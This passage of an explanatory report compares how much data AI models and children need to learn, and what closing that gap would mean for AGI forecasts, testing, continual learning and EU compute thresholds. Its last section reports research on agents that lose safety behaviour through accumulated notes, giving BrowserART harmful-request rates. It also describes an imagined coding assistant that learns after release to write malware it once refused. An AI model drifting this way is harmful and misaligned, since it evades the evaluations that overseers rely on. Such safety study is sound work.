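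Such gains are useful to BabyLM entrants, but points on a test don't convert directly into amounts of data. To match children, language models would need to learn from thousands of times less data, and none of these results suggests a reduction close to that.

### Practising inside a learned model

The savings in games are much larger. Most reinforcement learning for language models is model-free, meaning that the system tries something, receives a reward and adjusts its weights. Every adjustment needs a real attempt. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can practise or plan without acting.

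EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns each screen of an Atari game into a compact description. It learns to predict how an action will change that description and what reward will follow. Before each move, it samples several possible actions, predicts where each would lead, and repeatedly drops the less promising ones so it can search the rest more thoroughly. It also reanalyzes old games with its improved model, so it can learn more from the same experience.

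In the standard test, the system can take 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human benchmark is 1. The LessWrong post gives a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 over 26 games.

A few lopsided wins raise the average a lot, so it hides large differences between games. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11. In nine of those 11, people also beat every other deep-learning system in the comparison.

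| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The system does well when quick reactions bring frequent rewards, but badly when a player has to explore a large area or complete many steps before scoring. A learned model can predict only the kinds of events the system has already encountered, whereas a person guesses from the start that a key opens a door.

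Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025, learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game. It first trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play until it could simulate the game by generating video of what would happen after a given action. It then continued training entirely inside this simulation. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of correct decisions, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it after learning from recordings alone. It also outperformed earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

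It also learned most of what it could about the effects of actions with the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours. Similarly, a child watching other people sees what they do but not the commands their brains send to their muscles. Still, 2,500 hours is more than 300 eight-hour days of play.

Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero, for example, learned a board game by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. Imagined practice also takes up time in which people could be receiving data, because someone replaying yesterday's conversation is barely paying attention to anything new.

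If we want to know whether a network learns as a person does, the objection is right, and we should compare total exposure, including imagined games and repeated text. But a developer who can get only two hours of recordings cares about those two hours, and for that developer EfficientZero V2 is sample-efficient. One commenter on the post suggests that a person's imagination could also work much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

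Companies have not yet trained a frontier language model inside a general simulation of its environment. For programming and mathematics, running the code or checking the answer usually takes less compute than predicting the result. Training in simulation should help more where real attempts are slow or expensive. Even so, Waymo and Tesla, which already train their driving systems inside learned simulations, still use vast amounts of driving data.

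Another difficulty is that most learned models predict one small step at a time. A person planning a trip thinks about getting to the station, then catching the train, without imagining each footstep. Imagined practice would take much less computation if it were planned in larger steps, but few systems that practise inside a learned model can do this.

### Fast learning in context and slow learning in weights

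Today's language models need the fewest examples when they learn in context, from the text in their input. A model can pick up a new notation this way from one example. Its attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, combine the example with what the model learned in training. Once the example leaves the input, the model loses what it learned from it.

Training that changes a model's weights has lasting effects, but it takes a lot of text even when the model already knows a great deal. Kim and colleagues continued training a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24 to 31 percent after 4 billion tokens with ordinary settings. With better settings, repeated passes over the same text and an ensemble of eight models, the score reached 41 percent, slightly higher than with ordinary training on 73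 billion tokens. Even so, 4 billion tokens is far more than any mathematics student reads.

Reinforcement learning is also slow. Patel points out that a student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

Networks need a lot of slow learning before they can learn in context. They needed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens before they developed induction heads and could continue a pattern from their input. That is about 12 to 25 times the number of words in Patel's estimate for a person up to adulthood, or half that at two tokens per word. Continuing a pattern is only a small part of learning a task from examples. GPT-3, which made in-context learning widely known in 2020, had trained on 300 billion tokens.

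Particular networks needed these amounts of data, and other designs might need less. The artificial grids are interesting here because a network can predict them only by working out a new rule from its input each time. When Lee and colleagues gave the attention layers new random weights before language training, most of the benefit disappeared.

A five-year-old can learn the rules of a game from a short explanation and still remember them the next week. In-context learning lets a language model learn almost as quickly, and training its weights lets it retain what it learns, but no widely used method does both from so few examples.

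The difference might come from how the brain adjusts its connections. Networks learn by backpropagation, a calculation that works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. The brain probably does something else, because backpropagation requires precise coordination that neurons don't seem to have. According to the LessWrong post, a better rule is unlikely to explain the gap, since the alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed don't match backpropagation on large tasks. That is a reason to doubt those alternatives, but nobody knows what rule the brain uses.

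### Better learning or better data?

Models have improved enormously since GPT-3, but researchers disagree about how much of the progress comes from better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each example. Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much and attributes most of the progress to more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, because a model generates many attempts and then trains on the ones that work.

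Patel infers that data must be the main source of progress from how quickly developers of open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group, put them only about four months behind the best closed models. A competitor can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't learn its training methods that way. Patel therefore reasons that catching up would take longer if data weren't the main source of progress.

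However, competitors can also learn methods from published research. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The contest produced Muon, a new way of calculating weight updates, which developers later used in the open models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Open models could therefore have caught up quickly even if much of the progress came from better methods.

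The contest keeps the source of text the same, so better data can't explain its records. But it measures training time, which entrants can reduce by writing faster code as well as by getting the model to learn more from each token. The records therefore show that training has improved, but not how much of the improvement is in sample efficiency.

Slowrun is stronger evidence that methods can improve, because everyone uses the same 100 million tokens, so better data can't explain the 12.9-fold saving. BabyLM supports the same conclusion, since GPT-BERT beat GPT-2 by seven points on the language tasks with the same amount of text.

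These results don't contradict Patel's account of frontier models, since a method that works on a small corpus may be too expensive for a company that can still buy new text. Running 128 copies of a network for every token would cost more than it was worth for a chatbot. Researchers would have to train models with old and new methods on both old and new data, at a scale close to the frontier, to separate the two causes. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist as the corpus grows, but they tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, about a twenty-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on.

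## What a closed gap would change in forecasts of AI progress

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation advanced AI would take if machines learned as efficiently as people. The estimate was part of a report on "biological anchors", which used facts about brains and evolution to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Cotra's lifetime anchor supposes that training such a system takes as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and growing up takes about a billion seconds (some 30 years), the total is:

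$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Cotra gave this figure only 5 percent of the weight in the forecast. Most of the weight went to estimates that assume a network roughly as powerful as a brain needs as much data as neural networks usually do. The low weight was sensible, because companies already train models with about 20 lifetimes of computation, and those models still can't learn a new job the way a person does. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 33 trillion tokens needs about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 lifetimes. A lifetime's computation might be enough for a learner as efficient as a child, but nobody knows how to build one.

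Later forecasts also focused more on computation than on data. Trent Kannegieter, a writer on LessWrong, notes that Tom Davidson's first report on the subject assumed that the algorithms of 2020 could be powerful enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. According to a commenter on an Epoch AI newsletter, the more recent forecasts AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model assume that computing power for experiments will be a major constraint.

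Many forecasters also extend a trend in software. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. Ho suspects that most of this improvement comes from better data, and Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reaches the same conclusion from experience in the field. If they are right, anyone who extends the trend is assuming that data will keep improving. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* raises the possibility that pretraining progress will stall if synthetic text can't add much to what people have already written.

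### Could a brain-like algorithm arrive suddenly?

Byrnes thinks that AGI could run, and even train from scratch, on a single gaming graphics card. The cortex has a similar structure throughout and, in Byrnes's view, runs one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and people whose brains evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming and computers. Byrnes argues that language models lack this algorithm and that no amount of scaling will supply it. Once researchers find it, they should need very little hardware.

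Byrnes's guess is a thousandth of the computation that training language models took in 2022. Google's PaLM, trained that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would put the guess at about 1/400 of the lifetime anchor. The guess is so low mainly because Byrnes thinks the brain does less computation than others assume. It depends less on sample efficiency, so a better measurement of the data gap wouldn't change it much.

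Byrnes also expects very little warning before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. After the first impressive results, reaching it might take at most two years and 30 person-years of research. Language models reach a useful level quickly by imitating human text, but that text limits how far they can go beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Byrnes reasons that a system able to reach human level this way could pass it with little extra work.

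The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) disputes the part about hardware. Most known ways of learning from less data, such as practising in a learned simulation or generating extra text, use more computation. Its author doubts that anyone could train AGI with less than a thousand times the computation a good gaming card can supply, though the finished model might run on one. The post's main example of a method that saves both data and computation is early training on artificial grids, but Stern and colleagues found no saving in computation.

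But a survey of known methods can't rule out an unknown one. The post also argues that experience, size and learned simulations explain most of the gap, which leaves little for an undiscovered algorithm to explain. The measurements don't yet support this for language, where the largest demonstrated reduction in data is about 13-fold and the remaining gap is a factor of thousands.

Other critics doubt that the change would be sudden. They expect the first versions of a new method to be inefficient, so developers would run them on large clusters and combine them with language models, and capabilities would rise over a few years. Byrnes replies that an incomplete version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so most people would ignore it until it was nearly finished. The dispute over hardware may also have little effect on timing. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects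 data centres to be able to handle models with a quadrillion parameters within three to five years, and thinks companies could scale up the missing algorithm within a year of its invention.

### Does an unsolved problem mean a long wait?

In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) also believes that current methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six problems that researchers must solve first. The others are planning in nested steps, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. According to Bouchard, language models have brought no progress on any of the six, and nobody can predict when basic science will.

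One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, which would take 18.5 years to play at ten minutes each. It then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time by Bouchard's count, or about 13,300 years by the LessWrong post's. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

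Byrnes and Bouchard draw opposite conclusions from a similar premise, and we can't tell from the size of the gap which is right. If children learn language from 100,000 times less text, a better method probably exists, and *Headroom for AI development* treats the same gap as a sign that AI has a lot of room to improve. But someone could find that method next year or in 2080, so Bouchard's forecast depends on the claim that researchers have made almost no progress on the six problems, and on the assumption that they will keep working at about the same pace. It also depends on which event we want to forecast, since AI could change the economy before anyone solves all six.

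### Automating work with inefficient learners

Companies can afford to train models very inefficiently because they pay for the training once and then use the trained model billions of times. Patel uses this to explain how AI companies earn so much from models that lack human-like learning. Common accounting and programming tasks come up often enough that a company can collect examples of them and train the model on those.

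Suppose a company spends $100 million on experts, practice tasks and computation to teach a model to prepare tax returns. Spread over a billion sessions, that is 10 cents a session. But if only 50 people did the job, and each earned $100,000 a year, the company would need 20 years of their combined wages to recover the cost.

The LessWrong post similarly argues that automation could still be rapid even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people. People would keep an advantage mainly in jobs that are too small to justify the cost of training a model, or that change faster than a company can retrain one. Closing the gap would matter most for these jobs, because a model could then learn them from a few weeks of ordinary work.

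Robotics shows how much the gap can matter when data are expensive. According to Patel, people learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. Patel also thinks many office jobs involve new problems every day, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

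AI companies' spending may also show how close they think they are to a better learner. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that they pay an industry to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argues that this would make little sense if a human-like learner were close, because it could pick up those skills on the job. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A company unsure whether the breakthrough will take two years or ten might still train its models in skills that earn money now, especially if some of those skills help the models do AI research.

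### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

AI systems might close the gap themselves. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research organisation Forethought argues that a shortage of data would not stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while hardware stays roughly constant. Forethought expects such an explosion to produce learning methods at least as efficient as people's.

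The explosion would begin at about the point where a company's AI systems, working without people, made as much research progress as its human researchers would without AI. Together, the AI systems and researchers might do the work of ten times as many human researchers. If labour accounts for about half of progress in software and computation for the rest, software would improve roughly three times as fast (10^0.5). AI progress overall would be about twice as fast, since it also depends on hardware.

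A system that learned efficiently inside a data centre might still learn badly outside it. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks transfer poorly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero used the same algorithm to master both games. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and robot control. Researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as an online game or accounting software, and then try it on a few real jobs.

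Forethought distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage (whether it includes the relevant skills at all). Quantity shouldn't be a problem, because better software by definition gets the same capabilities from less data and computation, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. Quality is harder. Companies now improve their data largely by paying experts or adapting human work. Once models surpass the best people, they will have to create better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking at length about each one. Models can already learn beyond human level when checking an answer is easier than finding it, so Forethought expects progress to slow but not stop.

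### The paradigm tax

The problem of coverage leads to what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Models are good at working with the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If researchers invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and models would be worse at research with the new design than with the transformer.

The inventors could describe their discovery in a few papers, but an inefficient learner wouldn't learn much from so little material. The inventors would have to generate a large and varied collection of explanations, programs and exercises, or find a way to learn from less. Either would take time and computation. If they did neither, they might have to avoid promising ideas because they couldn't use them well. This burden disappears once models can master a new technique from about as much material as a person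 needs.

Forethought would be surprised if the paradigm tax and the shortage of better-than-human data together made the explosion take more than twice as long. It uses an example to show why progress could still accelerate. AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data made each step take 50 percent longer, the steps would take 6 months and 1.5 months.

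The factor of two is a judgement, and the argument for acceleration assumes that the shortage affects each step about equally. In the example, the second step would still be shorter than the first unless the shortage made it take at least six times as long as it otherwise would, compared with 1.5 times for the first. The slowdown could grow that much if each new design had less in common with anything people had written about, but Forethought doesn't estimate how it would grow.

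The factor of two also excludes two other possible delays. Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there are few recordings of people using good research judgement. It also accepts that some improvements to algorithms work only when companies keep adding computation. Progress accelerates only if a parameter called r is above 1. If half of past software progress relied on growing computation, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and progress would not accelerate. Forethought counts this as a shortage of computation, but it would affect a forecast in the same way as a shortage of data.

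### Does research judgement need efficient learning?

Good researchers have a sense of which experiments are worth running. *You can't skip exploration* calls this research taste and argues that people acquire it mainly by doing research in a particular field. In AI, this taste goes out of date quickly because the field changes fast.

The essay distinguishes two abilities that people call sample efficiency. One is learning more from a given observation, which is what comparisons between children and language models measure. The other is choosing more informative observations. A system could be good at one and bad at the other. For example, it might draw the right conclusion from a thousand experimental results but be unable to choose a useful next experiment.

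A reader of Forethought's newsletter used a similar argument to question the whole scenario. If researchers must keep updating their taste as the field changes, they have to learn it from relatively few experiments. An explosion might then be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, which is one of the explosion's expected results.

Forethought's text contains a partial answer. Thousands of copies of a model could read everything about a new technique and practise it in parallel, before any person had time to gain much experience with it. People could also keep doing the parts of research for which there was little data. But running more experiments takes more computers, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of computers by definition stays roughly the same. Thousands of copies could discuss an experiment that needs a lot of computing power, but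 they wouldn't have the hardware to run it many times. How much the models learn from each experiment therefore matters more when there is less hardware for experiments.

Qiushi Engine's work in BabyLM shows that AI can already choose and run experiments on sample efficiency, though only small and cheap ones so far.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would need relevant examples. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most skills require practice, and that for most of them AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. The internet contains a lot of advice about negotiating or running a company, but very few records of every step somebody took while doing it. Code is unusual because the text on the internet is the work itself.

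Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap. AI researchers in a data centre would have to judge their progress with tests, which can be misleading. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulations also can't reveal information that doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a product they have never had the chance to buy.

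The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects isolated AI systems to keep improving their scores without becoming much more capable elsewhere. On this view, superintelligence would arrive gradually, as companies used AI throughout the economy and learned from the results.

Forethought expects AI to learn jobs quickly once it is deployed, not to know every job beforehand. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience, far more than a human trainee needs. Reed's argument is therefore strong if a system must have every skill in advance, but weaker if it can learn on the job. Reed replies that researchers couldn't develop a system that learns this way without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

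Companies may also refuse to share their data. Forethought gives an example of three firms that make bread, butter and cheese and each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, each would earn $3. But if only two sold, the third would earn $4 and the other two would earn $1 between them. Each firm would rather be the one that holds out, so the deal could collapse even though all three would gain from it. Forethought still guesses that competition would push firms to adopt AI, and that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

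Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts Reed's view with that of Davidson, now at Forethought. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to overcome the shortage. Reed thinks small delays would add up to several years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would probably fail.

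Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for AI developers, gave Transformer an example of why building them is hard to speed up. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, the company needs experts in attacking models, and few are available to hire. McIntyre says that building environments too quickly produces "slop". This is evidence about current methods, which need a separate environment for each skill. A learner that could use ordinary recordings of people at work would need far fewer of these experts.

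### What data-hungry models have done

Models that learn inefficiently have already made major discoveries. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark expects AI to take over the whole process of AI research.

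Bouchard wrote in 2025 that anyone who thought AI systems could invent things, or were about to, misunderstood their abilities. The proofs are strong evidence against this, and they came without anyone closing the data gap. They also count against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research tools like search engines. In 2025 Byrnes compared the brain's undiscovered algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Finding the algorithm could still be a problem of that kind, but AI may now be what solves it.

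The record supports Patel's point that inefficient training can be worthwhile, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Forethought and Reed. There is an enormous amount of written mathematics and code, and a computer can check many of the answers, so Reed would expect AI to do best in these fields. Forethought also expects rapid progress there, since it thinks AI research will be one of the easier kinds of work to automate.

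Writing code is also only part of AI research. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged code representing very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 percent a year later. These figures don't measure whether the models have become better at choosing experiments or learning from the results.

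### Observations that would separate the positions

Some results would favour one forecast over another.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 100 million words, using one gaming card, matches models trained on trillions | Byrnes on cheap hardware |
| A model matches them with the same 100 million words but needs a data centre | The LessWrong post, on data savings that cost computation |
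| Old and new training methods give similar results on the same data, while new data improves both | Patel and Ho on data as the main source of progress |
| Models do research as well with a design known from a few papers as with the transformer | Forethought's claim that the paradigm tax is manageable |
| A learning method developed on code and mathematics quickly learns an unfamiliar job from ordinary recordings | Forethought over Reed |
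| Scores on tests of a profession keep rising, but employers in that profession see no improvement | Reed |
| AI companies buy much less expert data while their models keep gaining skills | An approaching human-like learner |
| AI does most AI research for several years, but the six problems remain unsolved | Bouchard |

Researchers could start measuring the paradigm tax now by giving a model similar research tasks on the transformer and on a design published after the model's training data ended. They would include the few available papers on the newer design in the model's input, then compare its results on the two sets of tasks. Human researchers would need to do the same tasks, to check whether the newer design might be harder for anyone to work with.

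In a discussion of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, one commenter suggests studying the actual tasks that AI would have to take over and finding out what stops it from doing them. The obstacle might be too few examples, poor generalisation or an inability to keep learning. A better learning algorithm would help with each to a different degree.

Patel's bet on software engineers will be easy to settle, but the result will be hard to interpret. If companies employ more of them in 2028, the reason may be that AI still struggles with unfamiliar problems, or that it has made software so cheap that people want far more of it.

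## What a closed gap would change in testing, monitoring and regulation

However fast AI progresses, people can correct a dangerous system only if they notice the problem in time. The oversight window is the time between the first detectable sign of a capability or fault and the point at which people can no longer correct it. Suppose a company first sees a model breaking into test computers in March, and by September thousands of strangers have copies of its weights. The window is six months, which is long enough only if the company can confirm the problem, decide what to do and fix it before the window closes:

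$$t_{\text{lost}} - t_{\text{sign}} > t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{fix}}$$

If confirming takes two months, deciding takes one and fixing takes two, the company has a month to spare.

A system that learned from as little data as a child does could change several of these terms. The first sign might come later, because nobody would need to assemble a large dataset. The window might close sooner if the system kept learning after release. But the fix might also take less time, because the system would need little data to learn a correction.

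Governments also have limited time to act. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, and classes better algorithms and new learning methods as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett warns that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return arrives, and recommends acting well before it.

### Notice from data collection

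Outsiders can now see signs that a company is teaching a model a profession. According to Forethought, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, reportedly had revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Anyone following this news could guess that AI models would soon improve at finance, and a regulator could start preparing tests.

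If each of 100 bankers worked 400 hours, the examples would cost about $6 million. A learner that needed a thousandth as many examples would need 40 hours of work costing $6,000, a project too small for newspapers to report.

Byrnes expects even less notice, and thinks a brain-like method might produce superintelligence before its developers have finished testing it. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train such a system, so Byrnes thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where the large data centres were and what they were running. Governments also can't realistically stop people from experimenting with small models and publishing the results. Byrnes points out that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck down the restrictions. Byrnes concludes that researchers should work out now how to test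 such systems, while the method still seems irrelevant.

This pessimism depends on the method needing very little hardware. If the first versions needed a large data centre, as Byrnes's critics expect, regulators would be able to notice the data centre even if the method used too little data to attract attention.

Data purchases are an imperfect warning of what a model can do, because they show what a company wants it to learn rather than what it has learned. Models also pick up some skills that nobody bought examples for. Even Forethought's fast learner would give some warning, since it would need access to workplaces, and a thousand people wearing cameras for four months would be hard to hide. Specialised jobs would give much less warning, because Forethought expects AI to learn each one by shadowing the only person who does it.

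### Testing a system that keeps learning

Many AI companies' safety policies focus on testing a model before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues this is not enough, because a model can do harm before the public has access to it. Relying on these tests also means assuming the model won't change after release.

That assumption mostly holds today. Developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so evaluators and users deal with the same model until the next version. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release and retains what it learns, would end this. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish learning within one session from two longer-lasting kinds. A system can save notes and read them in later sessions, as many products already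 do, or its weights can change. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, reported that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model whose weights change through everyday use. The coding company Cursor, however, was updating one of its specialised models several times a day.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, its weights change whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Many users who argue with its refusals are security staff with good reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to comply. Although nobody has attacked it, the model in use is no longer the one the evaluators tested.

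If a system keeps learning after deployment, its sample efficiency determines how quickly its behavior can change. Suppose evaluators repeat their tests after every 1,000 conversations. A system that needs 10,000 conversations to change a habit will change little between tests, while one that needs ten could change 100 habits.

Agents with fixed weights already drift in this way when they keep notes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, built agents on seven language models and let them collect notes from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites. The agents looked up three relevant notes at each step. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. Notes from a fixed set of harmless tasks raised this rate for every model on all three sets of requests.

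The table shows the percentage of the 100 harmful requests in the BrowserART test that succeeded with agents that kept adding notes as they worked. For the last column, the researchers replaced the notes with ordinary instructions of the same length.

| Model | Before | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
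| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the notes must have caused most of the change. The notes were about how to get things done, which seems to have made the agents more willing to act and less willing to refuse. Looking up more notes made this worse, and no model returned to its original level during the experiment. Claude's increase was only five requests, which would mean little if the other models hadn't moved the same way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that agents could lose some of their safety training as they accumulated memories.

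Freezing a system has risks too. *Position* (2026) argues that a fixed system becomes unsafe as the world around it changes, and that one that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules without complete retraining. This is a good reason to update systems, but they don't have to learn while people are using them. *Physical AI* (2026) proposes that robot developers collect experience from use, update the system offline, test its safety and its old and new skills, and release it only if it passes. Each released version would then be fixed. With greater sample efficiency, each update would need less data.

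Whether companies would wait for the tests is less certain. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says they are somewhat unlikely to release systems whose weights can change without limit. But it predicts that developers of open models eventually will, and competition might then push others to follow.

If companies release such systems, evaluators could try to predict how they will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting a system through long series of simulated interactions and testing it at intervals, with its learning switched off during the tests so that it can't learn to pass them. Evaluators would use the results to train a monitor to forecast changes in systems already in use. Simulations would be shorter for a fast learner, but there would be as many possible histories to cover. With 1,000 kinds of experience, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of ten.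 Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that tiny differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, as they do in weather. Evaluators could confirm this if they found one pair of simulations that diverged in this way, but they couldn't rule it out however many simulations they ran without finding one.

Developers could make the problem easier by limiting how much a system can change from the tested version, or by pausing and reversing its learning when the system becomes hard to predict. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends designs that store more of what a system learns as readable text. People can find and delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from a model's weights. The Oxford initiative suggests checking after every update whether the parts of a network that produce refusals still work, though researchers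 don't yet have mature methods for this.

Learning after release also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a fault. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer whose model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who gradually makes it discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the fault unintentionally and probably couldn't have detected it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled the model. If a system needs fewer examples to learn, an ordinary user can more easily change it by accident.

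### What compute thresholds would catch

Some laws use the computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs close scrutiny. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide what counts as a general-purpose model. They explain that computation combines the size of a model and the number of training examples into one figure that developers can easily estimate:

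$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. D counts every token the model processes in training, including repeats, because a repeated page takes as much computation as a new one. A method that needs less data because it repeats what it has could therefore use far more computation than ordinary training.

The first row of the table shows a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains once on 33 trillion tokens. In the next two rows, its corpus is 12.9 times smaller, which is the largest saving on the Slowrun benchmark. The third row also assumes the same 960 passes through the data.

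| Training method | Distinct tokens | Tokens processed | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33 trillion | 33 trillion | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Less data, one pass | 2.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Less data, 960 passes | 2.6 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | Yes |
| Byrnes's brain-like method | Unknown | Unknown | 2 × 10²² | No |

No one has shown how to achieve the outcome in the second row. The LessWrong post on the sample efficiency gap argues that most ways of saving data require more computation, so better data efficiency probably won't make rules about training computation irrelevant. A developer also can't avoid the EU threshold by moving the extra computation elsewhere. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model's total includes the computation used to generate synthetic data.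 Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that when a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes the computation used to train the large one.

A method that saved computation as well as data could fall below the regulatory thresholds. If Byrnes's brain-like system used a thousandth of GPT-4's total computation, it would take 2 × 10²² operations, which is below even the lower EU threshold. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists the size of the model and its dataset among the criteria. But the Commission would first have to find out that the model existed, and a small dataset would make an efficient learner look less dangerous than it was.

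The rules are also weak on learning after release. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't estimate the original computation for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. That much computation could train the model in the table on about 5.6 trillion more tokens. A fast learner might acquire a dangerous skill from a billion tokens, less than a 5,000th of that amount. Learning from notes or from examples in the input doesn't count as training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold laws it compared places duties on running a model.

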